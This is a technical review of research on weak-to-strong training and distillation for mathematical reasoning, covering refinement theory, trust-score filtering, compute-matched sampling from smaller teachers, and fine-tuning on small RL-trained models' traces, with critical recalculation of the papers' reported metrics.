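In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) asked whether such losses are specific to particular experiments. They studied refinement, in which the strong student sees the teacher's answers, writes new ones and trains on those. Their analysis covers a student with several of the teacher's examples in its prompt, as in Yang and colleagues' Stage I, and a student that corrects one teacher answer at a time. It does not cover the confidence filter.

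They assume that a language model has several ways of responding, which they call concepts. The model infers which concept applies to a question and answers accordingly. The ideal trained student has the same concepts as the untrained one and differs only in how often it uses each. The teacher has learned the task, so its answers give information about the right mixture of concepts, but it carries out each concept imperfectly. Nobody observes the concepts directly, and the student never sees an ideal answer to a question from the task.

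Under these assumptions, plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers mixes two biased sources, the untrained student and the teacher, and more data do not cancel the bias. Refinement does better, because the student writes the new answers with its own skill. The distribution of those answers is

$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *k* the concept. The first factor is how the student answers when it uses concept *k*, which is already right by assumption. The second is how often it uses that concept after seeing the teacher's material:

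$$\hat{q}(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, k')$$

Here *q*(*k′* | *x*) is how often the ideal student would use concept *k′*, and *P* is the chance that the real student infers *k* when the right concept is *k′*. Unless the student always infers correctly, some of its new answers come from the wrong concept.

Suppose the right concept is careful calculation, which solves 80% of problems, and the wrong one is a quick estimate, which solves 30%. If the student recognises 90% of the time from the teacher's examples that it should calculate carefully, and otherwise estimates, its new answers are right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the time. Asking it ten times as many questions would not change this accuracy.

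Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that would reach the ideal. It estimates the concepts separately from the student's and the teacher's outputs, matches them, and combines the student's version of each concept with the teacher's mixture. For this to work, the concepts must be statistically distinguishable, and the teacher's distorted version of each must still resemble the original more than any other concept. They tested a simple form of the procedure on a task where GPT-4o-mini had to adopt one of two personas. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement kept the accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. They say the procedure may not be practical for mathematical reasoning, where it is far from clear what the separate concepts would be.

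The result is about an idealised model, which favours refinement in one respect because it assumes that the student already has every skill it needs and only has to choose the right one. Real students also fail because they cannot solve the problem. The theory compares refinement with the best possible version of the student, so Shi and colleagues' students that beat their ceilings do not contradict it.

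### Learning when to trust the teacher

If repetition is a poor guide to correctness, a developer can try to learn a better one from problems with known answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a teacher's answer is right. Its input is the teacher's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) at the last token of the solution. Because the network learns from both right and wrong answers, it could in principle reject an error that the teacher makes every time.

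For mathematics, they trained the network on MATH problems and applied it to the teacher's solutions to Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. They kept the solutions with the highest trust scores, trained the student on them by reinforcement learning, and tested it on AIME problems. For the last row of the table, they instead trained the network on GSM8K, trained the student on 500 MATH problems, and tested it on 500 others.

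| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random selection | Selection by teacher's confidence | Selection by trust score | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B | 10.9% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
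| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

Confidence here is the probability that the teacher assigned to its own answer. Students trained on trusted answers came within about a point of those trained on the same number of problems with reference answers. In the Qwen experiments, though, random selection achieved most of this gain, and the trust score added only 0.6 to 2.4 points. Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards carry little information, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with a Llama student. That experiment is much more persuasive because random selection and selection by confidence both left the student worse than before training, while selection by trust score gained 5.3 of the 6.0 points that reference answers gave. The researchers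 did not compare the trust score with a filter based on repeated answers, like the one in Stage I above.

The trust score also favours easy questions. With the 1.7B teacher, 83% of the selected Omni-MATH problems came from the two easiest groups, which make up 25% of the collection. Only about 69% of the selected answers were correct. The method never returns to the hard problems, although the student could re-answer them as in Stage II.

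The network in this method learns from solved problems, which must resemble the new task. A network trained on MATH ranked a correct Omni-MATH solution above an incorrect one about 83% of the time, but one trained on chess puzzles did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 50%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used Omni-MATH's reference answers to decide how many solutions to keep, but not which ones. They propose setting this cut-off with a small sample of solved problems instead, and tested this on chess using 3,000 solved puzzles.

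## Many solutions from a cheap model against few from an expensive one

Filtering makes a teacher's solutions cleaner but leaves fewer of them, especially for hard problems. A small teacher can offset this loss by attempting every problem many times, since each attempt takes little compute. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer should use a fixed amount of compute to generate a few solutions with a large model or many with a small one.

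Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether a large model learns more from a smaller model's solutions than from its own, whereas Burns and colleagues had tried to recover abilities that the student already had. In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues trained only on solutions whose final answers matched the dataset's reference answers. The small model therefore wrote the worked steps, and the reference answers determined which solutions the student saw.

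### The budget rule

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it writes. A solution of *W* tokens from a model with *P* parameters therefore costs about 2*PW* operations, and *S* solutions to each of *n* problems cost *n* × *S* × *W* × 2*P*. Spending the same amount on a small and a large model means that

$$n \cdot S_{\text{small}} \cdot W \cdot 2P_{\text{small}} = n \cdot S_{\text{large}} \cdot W \cdot 2P_{\text{large}}$$

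The number of problems, the length and the factor of two cancel, which leaves

$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}} \, S_{\text{large}}$$

The team used the base versions of two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. The 27B model has three times as many parameters, so one solution from it takes as much computation as three from the 9B model. They tested a low budget (one solution per problem from the 27B model, three from the 9B model) and a high budget (ten and thirty).

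The length *W* cancels only if both models write equally long solutions. Bansal and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable because both models should write much the same solution to a given problem. They also ignored differences in hardware.

### Coverage, diversity and false positives

Coverage is the share of problems for which a model finds at least one correct solution. To estimate it for one problem, the team takes *M* solutions, of which *c* are correct, and calculates the chance that a random draw of *k* of them includes a correct one:

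$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \binom{M-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *k* are wrong. Suppose the 9B model solves a problem in two of ten attempts and the 27B model in four of ten. The low budget allows three attempts from the 9B model. There are 120 ways to choose three of its ten solutions and 56 ways to choose three of the eight wrong ones, so its coverage is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The same budget allows one attempt from the 27B model, which gives a coverage of 40%. The 9B model is therefore more likely to produce a correct solution to train on, even though it is half as accurate.

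A larger budget shrinks this advantage. If the 9B model still succeeds 20% of the time and the 27B model 40%, the chance of solving the problem at least once is 99.9% with thirty attempts by the 9B model and 99.4% with ten by the 27B model. More attempts also don't help on a problem that the small model never solves.

Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The reported values seem to leave out problems a model did not solve, since a model with one attempt per problem has a diversity of exactly 1.

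A false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. One MATH problem asks for the probability that three dice show numbers whose product is 180. The dice must show a five and two sixes, which can occur in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. A model wrote that the numbers must be 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, then listed only three of their six orders and also arrived at 1/72. Comparing final answers cannot catch this, so the student trains on the faulty reasoning as if it were sound.

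### What the two Gemma models produced

On the MATH training problems, the 9B model's coverage was 11 percentage points higher than the 27B model's at the low budget and 6 points higher at the high budget. Its diversity was 86% higher at the low budget and 125% higher at the high one. Bansal and colleagues give few absolute values, but the rest follow from these differences:

| | 27B, one attempt | 9B, three attempts | 27B, ten attempts | 9B, thirty attempts |
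|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 32% | 43% | 65% | 71% |
| Diversity | 1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 11 |
| Correct solutions per 100 problems | 32 | 80 | 320 | 780 |

The paper attributes the 43% to thirty attempts in one passage but gives 70.7% for thirty attempts elsewhere. The 43% fits the paper's other numbers only if it comes from three attempts.

The table also gives each model's accuracy before training. The 9B model produced 80 correct solutions in 300 attempts, or 27%, which agrees with the coverage the paper reports for a single attempt. The 27B model was right about 32% of the time, so the teacher was only about five points weaker than the student. With models this close in skill, it is not surprising that three attempts from the 9B model were more useful than one from the 27B model.

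If the 9B model had a 27% chance of solving each problem, three attempts per problem would solve 61% of them. They actually solve 43%, because the model's successes cluster on the easy problems, where a second or third correct solution adds diversity but doesn't increase the number of problems solved.

On GSM8K, the coverage advantage was 8 points at the low budget and 1 point at the high budget, where both models had solved nearly every problem. Diversity was 134% and 158% higher.

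The 9B model's solutions also had more false positives, by 7 points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. The researchers got these figures by reading 50 randomly chosen solutions per model. If about one solution in five is a false positive, the difference between two samples of 50 has a standard error of about eight points, so their reading alone would be weak evidence. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 500 solutions and gave similar results.

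### Training the 27B model on the 9B model's solutions

The team fine-tuned three students (the older Gemma 7B, the 9B model and the 27B model) on the 9B model's correct solutions and, separately, on the 27B model's. The table shows how much higher each student scored after training on the 9B model's solutions than on the 27B model's, as a percentage of the latter score.

| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
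|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | no difference |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Only the 27B student learned from a weaker model, and in all four cases it did better with the 9B model's solutions than with its own. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite with the much weaker Gemma-2b as the teacher, whereas the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models were almost equally good.

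The gains are relative, so they are smaller than they look. On a score in the low forties, a 5.8% gain is about 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 MATH test problems. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about three points, so any one of these results could be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, since the 9B model's solutions did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent because they share training data.

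Bansal and colleagues did not report the 27B model's test score before training, so their experiment shows which data made the better student for the same amount of compute, but not how much either set improved it. They chose settings more carefully than Shi and colleagues, using 500 separate problems to pick the best checkpoint, though that choice still relied on reference answers.

Part of the 9B model's advantage may come from less repetition in training. At the low budget, the 27B student trained for 600 steps of 32 solutions each, whichever data it received. That is about eight passes over the roughly 2,400 correct solutions from the 27B model, but only about three over the 6,000 from the 9B model. At the high budget, steps and solutions both increase about tenfold, so the number of passes stays about the same. More passes raise the risk of overfitting, although choosing the best checkpoint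 limits its effect.

To separate the effects of coverage and diversity, the team built two reduced sets from the 9B model's data. One kept a single correct solution for every problem the model solved in thirty attempts, which preserved coverage but cut diversity from 11 to 1. The other came from one attempt per problem, so it had low coverage as well as low diversity. All three students did best with the full set and worst with the single attempts, so both properties help.

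Even when the team used only 500 training problems, the 27B student did 5.1% better with the 9B model's solutions than with its own.

Although the 9B model's solutions contained more false positives, the students trained on them reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than those trained on the 27B model's solutions. This comparison used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the students' reasoning three times.

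### A repeat with Llama models

In the 2025 version of the paper, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 8B student scored 36.4% on MATH after training on its own solutions and 38.2% after training on the 3B model's solutions, a difference of nine problems out of 500.

The smaller Llama model was hardly weaker, though. With three attempts per problem, it solved 67% of the training problems and found an average of 2.2 different correct solutions per solved problem. For every 100 problems, that is about 147 correct solutions in 300 attempts, or 49%. The 8B model also solved 49% with its single attempts, so the budget rule gave the 3B model three times as many attempts of about the same quality.

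Both of the 8B student's final scores are also more than ten points below the 49% it scored on the training problems before fine-tuning. These scores come from different problems, and the model may have seen the training problems in pre-training. But a drop this large suggests that fine-tuning on either set of solutions made the 8B model worse, and that the 3B model's set only did less harm.

### Conditions under which the advantage disappears

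The result depends on the smaller model supplying more solutions. When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each model, all three students did worse with the 9B model's data than with the 27B model's. They suggest this is why developers had preferred strong teachers. Earlier comparisons had used equal numbers of solutions, and so had used more computation on the strong model.

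Splitting the budget did not help much either. Five solutions from the 27B model and fifteen from the 9B model covered 68.8% of the problems, slightly fewer than thirty solutions from the 9B model alone did. Training on the mixture gave worse results for the 7B and 27B students and slightly better ones for the 9B student.

The team also tested the students on Functional MATH, which contains variations on MATH problems, where memorised solutions should help less. The 7B student kept an advantage of about 6% when trained on the 9B model's data. For the 27B student, the two sets of training data gave almost equal results, with a gap of 2% in one of four settings. The weak-to-strong gain is the paper's least robust result, since the same data continued to help the smaller students.

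On programming tasks, the team replaced reference answers with unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. They trained on 324 problems and tested on 164 others. At the low budget, the two smaller students did better with the 9B model's solutions, while the 27B student did about equally well with either set. At the high budget, where both models solved about the same share of the training problems, the 7B student did better with the 27B model's solutions and the 9B student did better with the 9B model's. The researchers suspect the small number of problems contributed to the mixed results.

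Having reference answers to check solutions against matters most. When Bansal and colleagues trained on every solution without checking any, more than 65% of the solutions from each Gemma model were wrong, and training on the 27B model's data gave slightly better results. At the accuracies above, thirty attempts at 27% leave about 22 wrong solutions per problem, while ten attempts at 32% leave about seven. Without checking, sampling more from a weak teacher mostly adds wrong solutions.

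They also had Gemini models judge the solutions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper one, checked the 9B model's solutions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro checked the 27B model's. This cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but the 27B model's data still did slightly better. Both judges were much better at MATH than the student, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where no stronger supervisor is available.

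The effect of training on wrong final answers may depend on more than how many there are, but in this experiment the cheap teacher's advantage disappeared without reference answers.

### Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro

The largest gains in the paper come from a comparison that is not weak-to-strong. Bansal and colleagues trained the three Gemma students on solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google had not published the sizes of the Gemini models, so the team used their prices instead. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost $10.50 from Pro and $0.30 from Flash, a ratio of 35, so they took one solution per problem from Pro and 35 from Flash.

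| Student | 35 Flash solutions instead of one from Pro | Five Flash solutions instead of one from Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +31.6% | +19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.4% | +9.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +10.9% | +5.7% |

Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once in 35 attempts and 69% in five. Pro solved 61.1% in a single attempt. Five Flash solutions cost about a seventh as much as one Pro solution, yet students trained on them performed better.

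Flash was weaker than Pro, but both were stronger than every student. Between 40% and 48% of the Gemini solutions were wrong before filtering, so Flash was right more than half the time, while the 27B Gemma model was right about a third of the time. The experiment gives good reason to use the cheaper of two strong teachers, but no evidence that a model can learn from one weaker than itself.

However, when the answers were not checked, the 7B and 9B students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35. The team attributes this to the larger number of wrong solutions among the 35.

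### When one model writes much longer solutions

The Gemma and Llama models in these experiments were not reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. In such models the trace makes up most of the bill. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the median share of reasoning tokens at 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning enabled. If the lengths differ, they no longer cancel, and the budget rule becomes

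$$\frac{S_{\text{small}}}{S_{\text{large}}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}} \, W_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}} \, W_{\text{small}}}$$

If the 9B model's solutions were three times as long as the 27B model's, both models would use the same computation per solution. With equal numbers of solutions, the 9B model's data gave worse results.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4B Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and output from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens per answer. With reasoning on, one solution from the 4B model takes about as much computation as a 1,943-token solution from an 18B model.

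*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured answer length across many models on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 9B model's answers were 4.4 times as long as the largest model's, and its accuracy was 21.5% compared with 67.5%. The largest model has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Counting those 17 billion, the original rule would allow the 9B model 1.9 solutions for each one from the large model. Adjusting for the measured lengths reduces this to about 0.4, so the 9B model would produce fewer solutions, and a much smaller share of them would be right.

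This comparison probably overstates the usual difference. Du and colleagues chose problems on which models varied most in the number of tokens they used, and the computation per token ignores the memory needed to hold 397 billion parameters. But the comparison shows that the equal-length assumption can reverse the answer, and it conflicts with a prediction in the original paper. Bansal and colleagues found that, among 17 open models, small ones were improving faster on MATH than large ones, so they expected their result to become more relevant with time.

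Cost per token alone is equally misleading. In Du and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest effort and GPT-5.4 at medium effort had almost the same accuracy, 82.5% and 82.0%. The completion costs they report imply that a token from the DeepSeek model was about 53 times cheaper, so the rule used for the Gemini comparison would take 53 solutions from it for each one from GPT-5.4. But the DeepSeek model wrote 26.3 times as many tokens per answer, so the price of one solution from GPT-5.4 paid for only about two from DeepSeek.

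The cost of an answer depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano despite its lower list price, because it processed more tokens. On the analog circuit questions of *Razavi-Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon at the same price per token, but wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. An experiment that matched models by price per token would take one answer from each, although Argon could supply three or four answers for the price of one from Carbon.

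Price ratios also change too quickly to be a good measure of computation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of ordinary models to 0.51 times within two quarters, as DeepSeek-R1 brought competition. A developer who repeated the Gemini comparison at the start and end of that period would get very different numbers of solutions even if the models' skill had not changed. Counting the tokens each model writes on a small sample of problems would avoid much of this variation.

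Longer solutions also take more computation to train on, which the budget rule leaves out. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) estimate that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary solutions. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with and without reasoning and trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the results. For the same amount of computation, training on ordinary answers was best or nearly best in most configurations. Reasoning traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks and for students of at least 7 billion parameters.

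Collecting many solutions per problem still seems to work with long traces. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning models and found that taking up to 16 answers per question from a teacher helped significantly. They trained a 7B student on answers from much stronger teachers, so their result supports collecting many solutions but not weak-to-strong training. Filtering the answers didn't help significantly, whereas in the Gemma experiments filtering determined which teacher was better.

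Money may also be better spent on new problems than on more solutions to the same ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways to spend money on training data for agents and found that collecting more trajectories for existing tasks gave the smallest return per dollar. New tasks, at about $0.18 each, gave a better return. That study used reinforcement learning, so the finding may not carry over to fine-tuning on written solutions. In Bansal and colleagues' setting, a new problem would also need a reference answer, whereas another solution to an old problem costs only the computation to generate it.

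## Long reasoning traces from small models that were trained by reinforcement learning

Bansal and colleagues' small model made up for its errors by attempting each problem many times. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used only one solution per problem, but their small models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. After such training, a model tends to write longer reasoning traces. The team wanted to know whether a larger model could learn to do the same by fine-tuning on a small model's traces, which takes much less computation than training the larger model with reinforcement learning.

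The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues took them from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models that another group had trained on MATH problems by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. None of the students had this training.

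Each teacher wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens for every training problem, which came from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. The team then fine-tuned students on all of a teacher's traces, only on those with a correct final answer, or only on those with an incorrect one. They tested the students on 500 MATH problems and on four other sets:

- OlympiadBench, with 675 olympiad-level problems
- Minerva, with undergraduate questions in science and mathematics
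- AMC, with 40 questions from a 2023 American mathematics competition
- GPQA, with 198 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote

### A 1.5B teacher and a 7B student

The paper's main example pairs the 1.5B teacher with the 7B student. Their scores on MATH were as follows.

| Model | Score | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1.5B) | 59.0% | 295 |
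| Student before training | 60.2% | 301 |
| Student, all traces | 71.2% | 356 |
| Student, correct traces only | 79.0% | 395 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 401 |

The teacher was less than a quarter of the student's size but almost as good at the task. Across all five tests, the teacher averaged 30.9% and the student 30.7%. Even so, the student solved 55 more MATH problems after fine-tuning on all the traces, too many to plausibly be chance. Fine-tuning on only the correct traces added another 39, which left the student six problems short of reinforcement learning, a difference that could be chance.

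The paper's abstract states that weak teachers can recover "close to 94%" of the gains from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from this pair on this test, with only the correct traces. With all the traces, the pair recovered 58%.

The difference matters because selecting the correct traces requires reference answers. The teacher's own reinforcement learning also used reference answers, so they influenced the unfiltered result too. The teacher had trained on problems from the same dataset, so it probably generated some of its traces for problems on which it had already earned rewards. Yang and colleagues avoided this overlap by giving the teacher and the student separate halves of the training problems.

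A developer who has all these answers could use them to train the student directly with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a small model's traces can save computation, and it provides less evidence about problems whose answers nobody knows.

### Reasoning Gap Recovered

Yuan and colleagues call their measure Reasoning Gap Recovered. It is the performance gap recovered from the 2023 experiment, with the teacher's score after its reinforcement learning as the floor and the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. For the main pair, the calculation is

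$$\frac{79.0 - 59.0}{80.2 - 59.0} = \frac{20.0}{21.2} = 94\%$$

This ceiling is more demanding than one from fine-tuning on reference solutions. The measure still leaves out the student's score before training, but this makes little difference in the main pair because the teacher and the student started almost level. Reinforcement learning raised the untrained student's score by 20 points, and training on the correct traces raised it by 18.8, which is also 94% of that gain.

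The omission is serious when the teacher is much weaker. The 0.5B teacher solved 32.2% of the MATH problems. After fine-tuning on all its traces, the 7B student fell from 60.2% to 52.0%, a loss of 41 problems, but the Reasoning Gap Recovered is

$$\frac{52.0 - 32.2}{80.2 - 32.2} = 41\%$$

Training on these traces lowered the student's score by 8.2 points from its starting level, whereas reinforcement learning would have raised it by 20. The share of the reinforcement learning gain recovered is therefore −41%.

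With the 14B teacher and the 32B student, the floor on MATH was 80.6% and the ceiling was 82.2%, a difference of only eight problems. The student trained on the correct traces solved eight more problems than the ceiling model, so its Reasoning Gap Recovered was 200%.

The ratio can even rise as the student gets worse. On Minerva, the 14B teacher scored 47.79%, higher than the supposed ceiling of 46.69%. The 32B student scored 45.59% after training on all the teacher's traces, so it did worse than both. Both differences in the formula are then negative, and they yield a Reasoning Gap Recovered of 200%:

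$$\frac{45.59 - 47.79}{46.69 - 47.79} = \frac{-2.20}{-1.10} = 200\%$$

The version that trained on the correct traces did worse still, at 44.85%, and its Reasoning Gap Recovered is 267%.

These values carry over into the paper's averages, because Yuan and colleagues average the five ratios and not the five scores. For the 14B teacher and the 32B student, they report an average of 135% with all traces and 175% with correct ones. The average scores give 83% and 105%:

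| Model | Average score on the five tests |
|---|---|
| Teacher (14B) | 54.71% |
| Student (32B), all traces | 58.73% |
| Student (32B), correct traces only | 59.83% |
| Student (32B) after reinforcement learning | 59.57% |

The student trained on all traces scored below the ceiling on average, although its ratio of 135% suggests a score well above the ceiling.

The main pair has a similar problem with GPQA. Each of the 198 questions has four options, so random guessing gets about 50 right. The 1.5B teacher got 51 right and the 7B student got 56 after reinforcement learning, which is the ceiling, so both were close to guessing. The student trained on correct traces got 66 right, 15 more than its teacher. Dividing 15 by the five-question gap between teacher and ceiling gives 300%, which raises the pair's average ratio to 141%. Calculating the ratio from the average scores instead gives 108%.

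### Weaker and stronger teachers

The full set of MATH scores shows how much the outcome depended on the teacher.

| Student | Before training | After reinforcement learning | Teacher (its own score) | All traces | Correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 60.2% | 80.2% | 0.5B (32.2%) | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 7B | 60.2% | 80.2% | 1.5B (59.0%) | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| 14B | 62.2% | 80.6% | 1.5B (59.0%) | 70.2% | 76.0% |
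| 14B | 62.2% | 80.6% | 7B (77.8%) | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| 32B | 60.4% | 82.2% | 1.5B (59.0%) | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| 32B | 60.4% | 82.2% | 7B (77.8%) | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| 32B | 60.4% | 82.2% | 14B (80.6%) | 83.6% | 83.8% |

The paper gives 78.8% elsewhere for the fourth-row student, which trained on all traces. The difference of six problems doesn't affect the overall pattern.

The 7B and 14B teachers were smaller than their students but scored 16 to 20 points higher than the students did before training, so their results are ordinary cases of a student learning from a better model. The 1.5B teacher was slightly worse than all three students, and only the 0.5B teacher was much worse.

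Using reference answers to drop wrong traces helped most with the weakest teachers. It raised the student's score by 17.2 points with the 0.5B teacher and by 5.8 to 7.8 points with the 1.5B teacher, but by less than one point with the two larger teachers. Training on only the correct traces from a model that solved a third of the test problems lifted the 7B student nine points above its starting score, whereas training on all of that model's traces harmed the student. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar pattern with Gemma models.

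Yuan and colleagues emphasise that larger teachers bring diminishing returns, and conclude that weak teachers often suffice. When the 32B student trained on all traces, replacing the 1.5B teacher with the 7B one raised its MATH score by 11.4 points. Replacing the 7B teacher with a 32B one added only 0.4 points.

But the teachers' own scores flatten in the same way. The 7B teacher was 18.8 points better than the 1.5B one, while the 32B model after reinforcement learning was only 4.4 points better than the 7B one. The student already scored 81.6% and reinforcement learning took it to 82.2%, so it could gain little from the larger teachers. The results support using a 7B teacher for a 32B student on MATH, but this teacher started 17 points ahead of the student. With the 1.5B teacher and no filter, the same student ended 12 points below its ceiling.

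### Teachers with and without reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a teacher needs reinforcement learning. They gave the 7B student traces from Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained by reinforcement learning. Using larger teachers did not meaningfully improve the student.

In the most informative comparison, the student scored 71.2% on MATH after learning from the 1.5B teacher with reinforcement learning and 67.2% after learning from the 32B teacher without it. The gap is 20 problems, or four points, with a standard error of about three points. That would be modest evidence alone, but the small teacher also led to better students on the three other tests in the comparison.

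The two teachers were about equally accurate on MATH, at 59.0% and 60.4%, so a difference in accuracy on that test cannot explain why one taught better. On the 40 AMC questions, the large teacher answered 17 correctly and the small one 11. Yet the student, which got 16 right before training, got 21 right after learning from the small teacher and still 16 after learning from the large one.

The paper reports these results as changes relative to each teacher's score. The student of the 1.5B teacher scored 91% higher than its teacher, while the student of the 32B teacher scored 5.9% lower than its teacher. A weak teacher is easier to improve on, so these percentages exaggerate the difference between the students, which was five questions.

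Yuan and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning in the teacher's traces matters more than the teacher's size or accuracy. This is a reasonable reading, but reinforcement learning changes several things at once. It can make a model write more steps, finish its solutions and present its answers in the expected form. It may also have made the small teacher more accurate on the training problems than its test score suggests, since the teacher had been trained on problems from that dataset. The comparison cannot show which of these changes helped the student.

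Some of the students' gains seem to have come from answering in the right form. Before training, the 7B student got only 28 of the 198 GPQA questions right, far fewer than expected from random guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After fine-tuning on the 1.5B teacher's traces, which were all about mathematics, it got 63 right. The untrained students may also have been capable of more on the mathematics tests, because the paper's prompts included an instruction to reason step by step but no worked examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, four examples tripled an untrained student's score.

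Fine-tuning on the traces made the students write longer answers. On the AMC questions, the untrained 7B student wrote 883 tokens per answer on average. It wrote 1,122 after reinforcement learning and 1,546 after fine-tuning on the 1.5B teacher's traces. The other two students went from about 600 tokens to between about 1,400 and 1,560. These traces are still much shorter than those of the later 4B Qwen model with its reasoning mode on.

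In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), reinforcement learning from weak supervision substantially improved a 3B Llama model only after the model was fine-tuned on explicit reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on final answers was not enough, which supports the idea that the written steps matter.

### The cost of training

Yuan and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the 7B student on the 1.5B teacher's correct traces took 1/25 of the training time of reinforcement learning and gave 2.92% higher performance. An earlier draft of *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* gives the figure as 1/10 for training on all the traces. If training time is proportional to the amount of text, the correct traces made up about 40% of the text. That would be consistent with the teacher solving fewer than half of the harder training problems.

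The fine-tuned student averaged 50.76% over the five tests, compared with 49.32% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, so the student's relative gain was 2.92%. The average gives the 40 AMC questions as much weight as the 500 MATH problems. The student's lead came mostly from two more correct answers on AMC and ten more on GPQA, where both models were close to guessing. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 27 more problems on MATH and OlympiadBench.

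The time saved looks much smaller when the teacher's training is included. Yuan and colleagues started from teachers that others had already trained, and their comparison of training times appears to cover only the student. Assume that reinforcement learning takes time proportional to the number of parameters, and that both models need equally many attempts of equal length. Training the 1.5B teacher then takes 1.5/7, or 21%, of the time needed to train the 7B student the same way. Fine-tuning the student adds 1/25, or 4%. The total is about a quarter of the time for reinforcement learning on the student, which is a fourfold saving.

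| Teacher and student | Teacher's reinforcement learning | Student's fine-tuning | Total, as a share of reinforcement learning on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B | 21% | 4% | 25% |
| 7B and 32B | 22% | 4% | 26% |
| 14B and 32B | 44% | 4% | 48% |

This rough estimate assumes that the factor of 25 also holds for the larger students, and it ignores the computation needed to write the traces. Small models may need more or fewer attempts before they improve. A developer can also use one teacher for several students, as Yuan and colleagues did with the 1.5B model, and so train the teacher only once. If the teacher already exists, the relevant factor is 25.

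### Traces that end in a wrong answer

For three of the pairs, Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on traces with incorrect final answers. The average scores over the five tests were:

| Teacher and student | Before training | All traces | Correct traces only | Incorrect traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 7B and 14B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
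| 14B and 32B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

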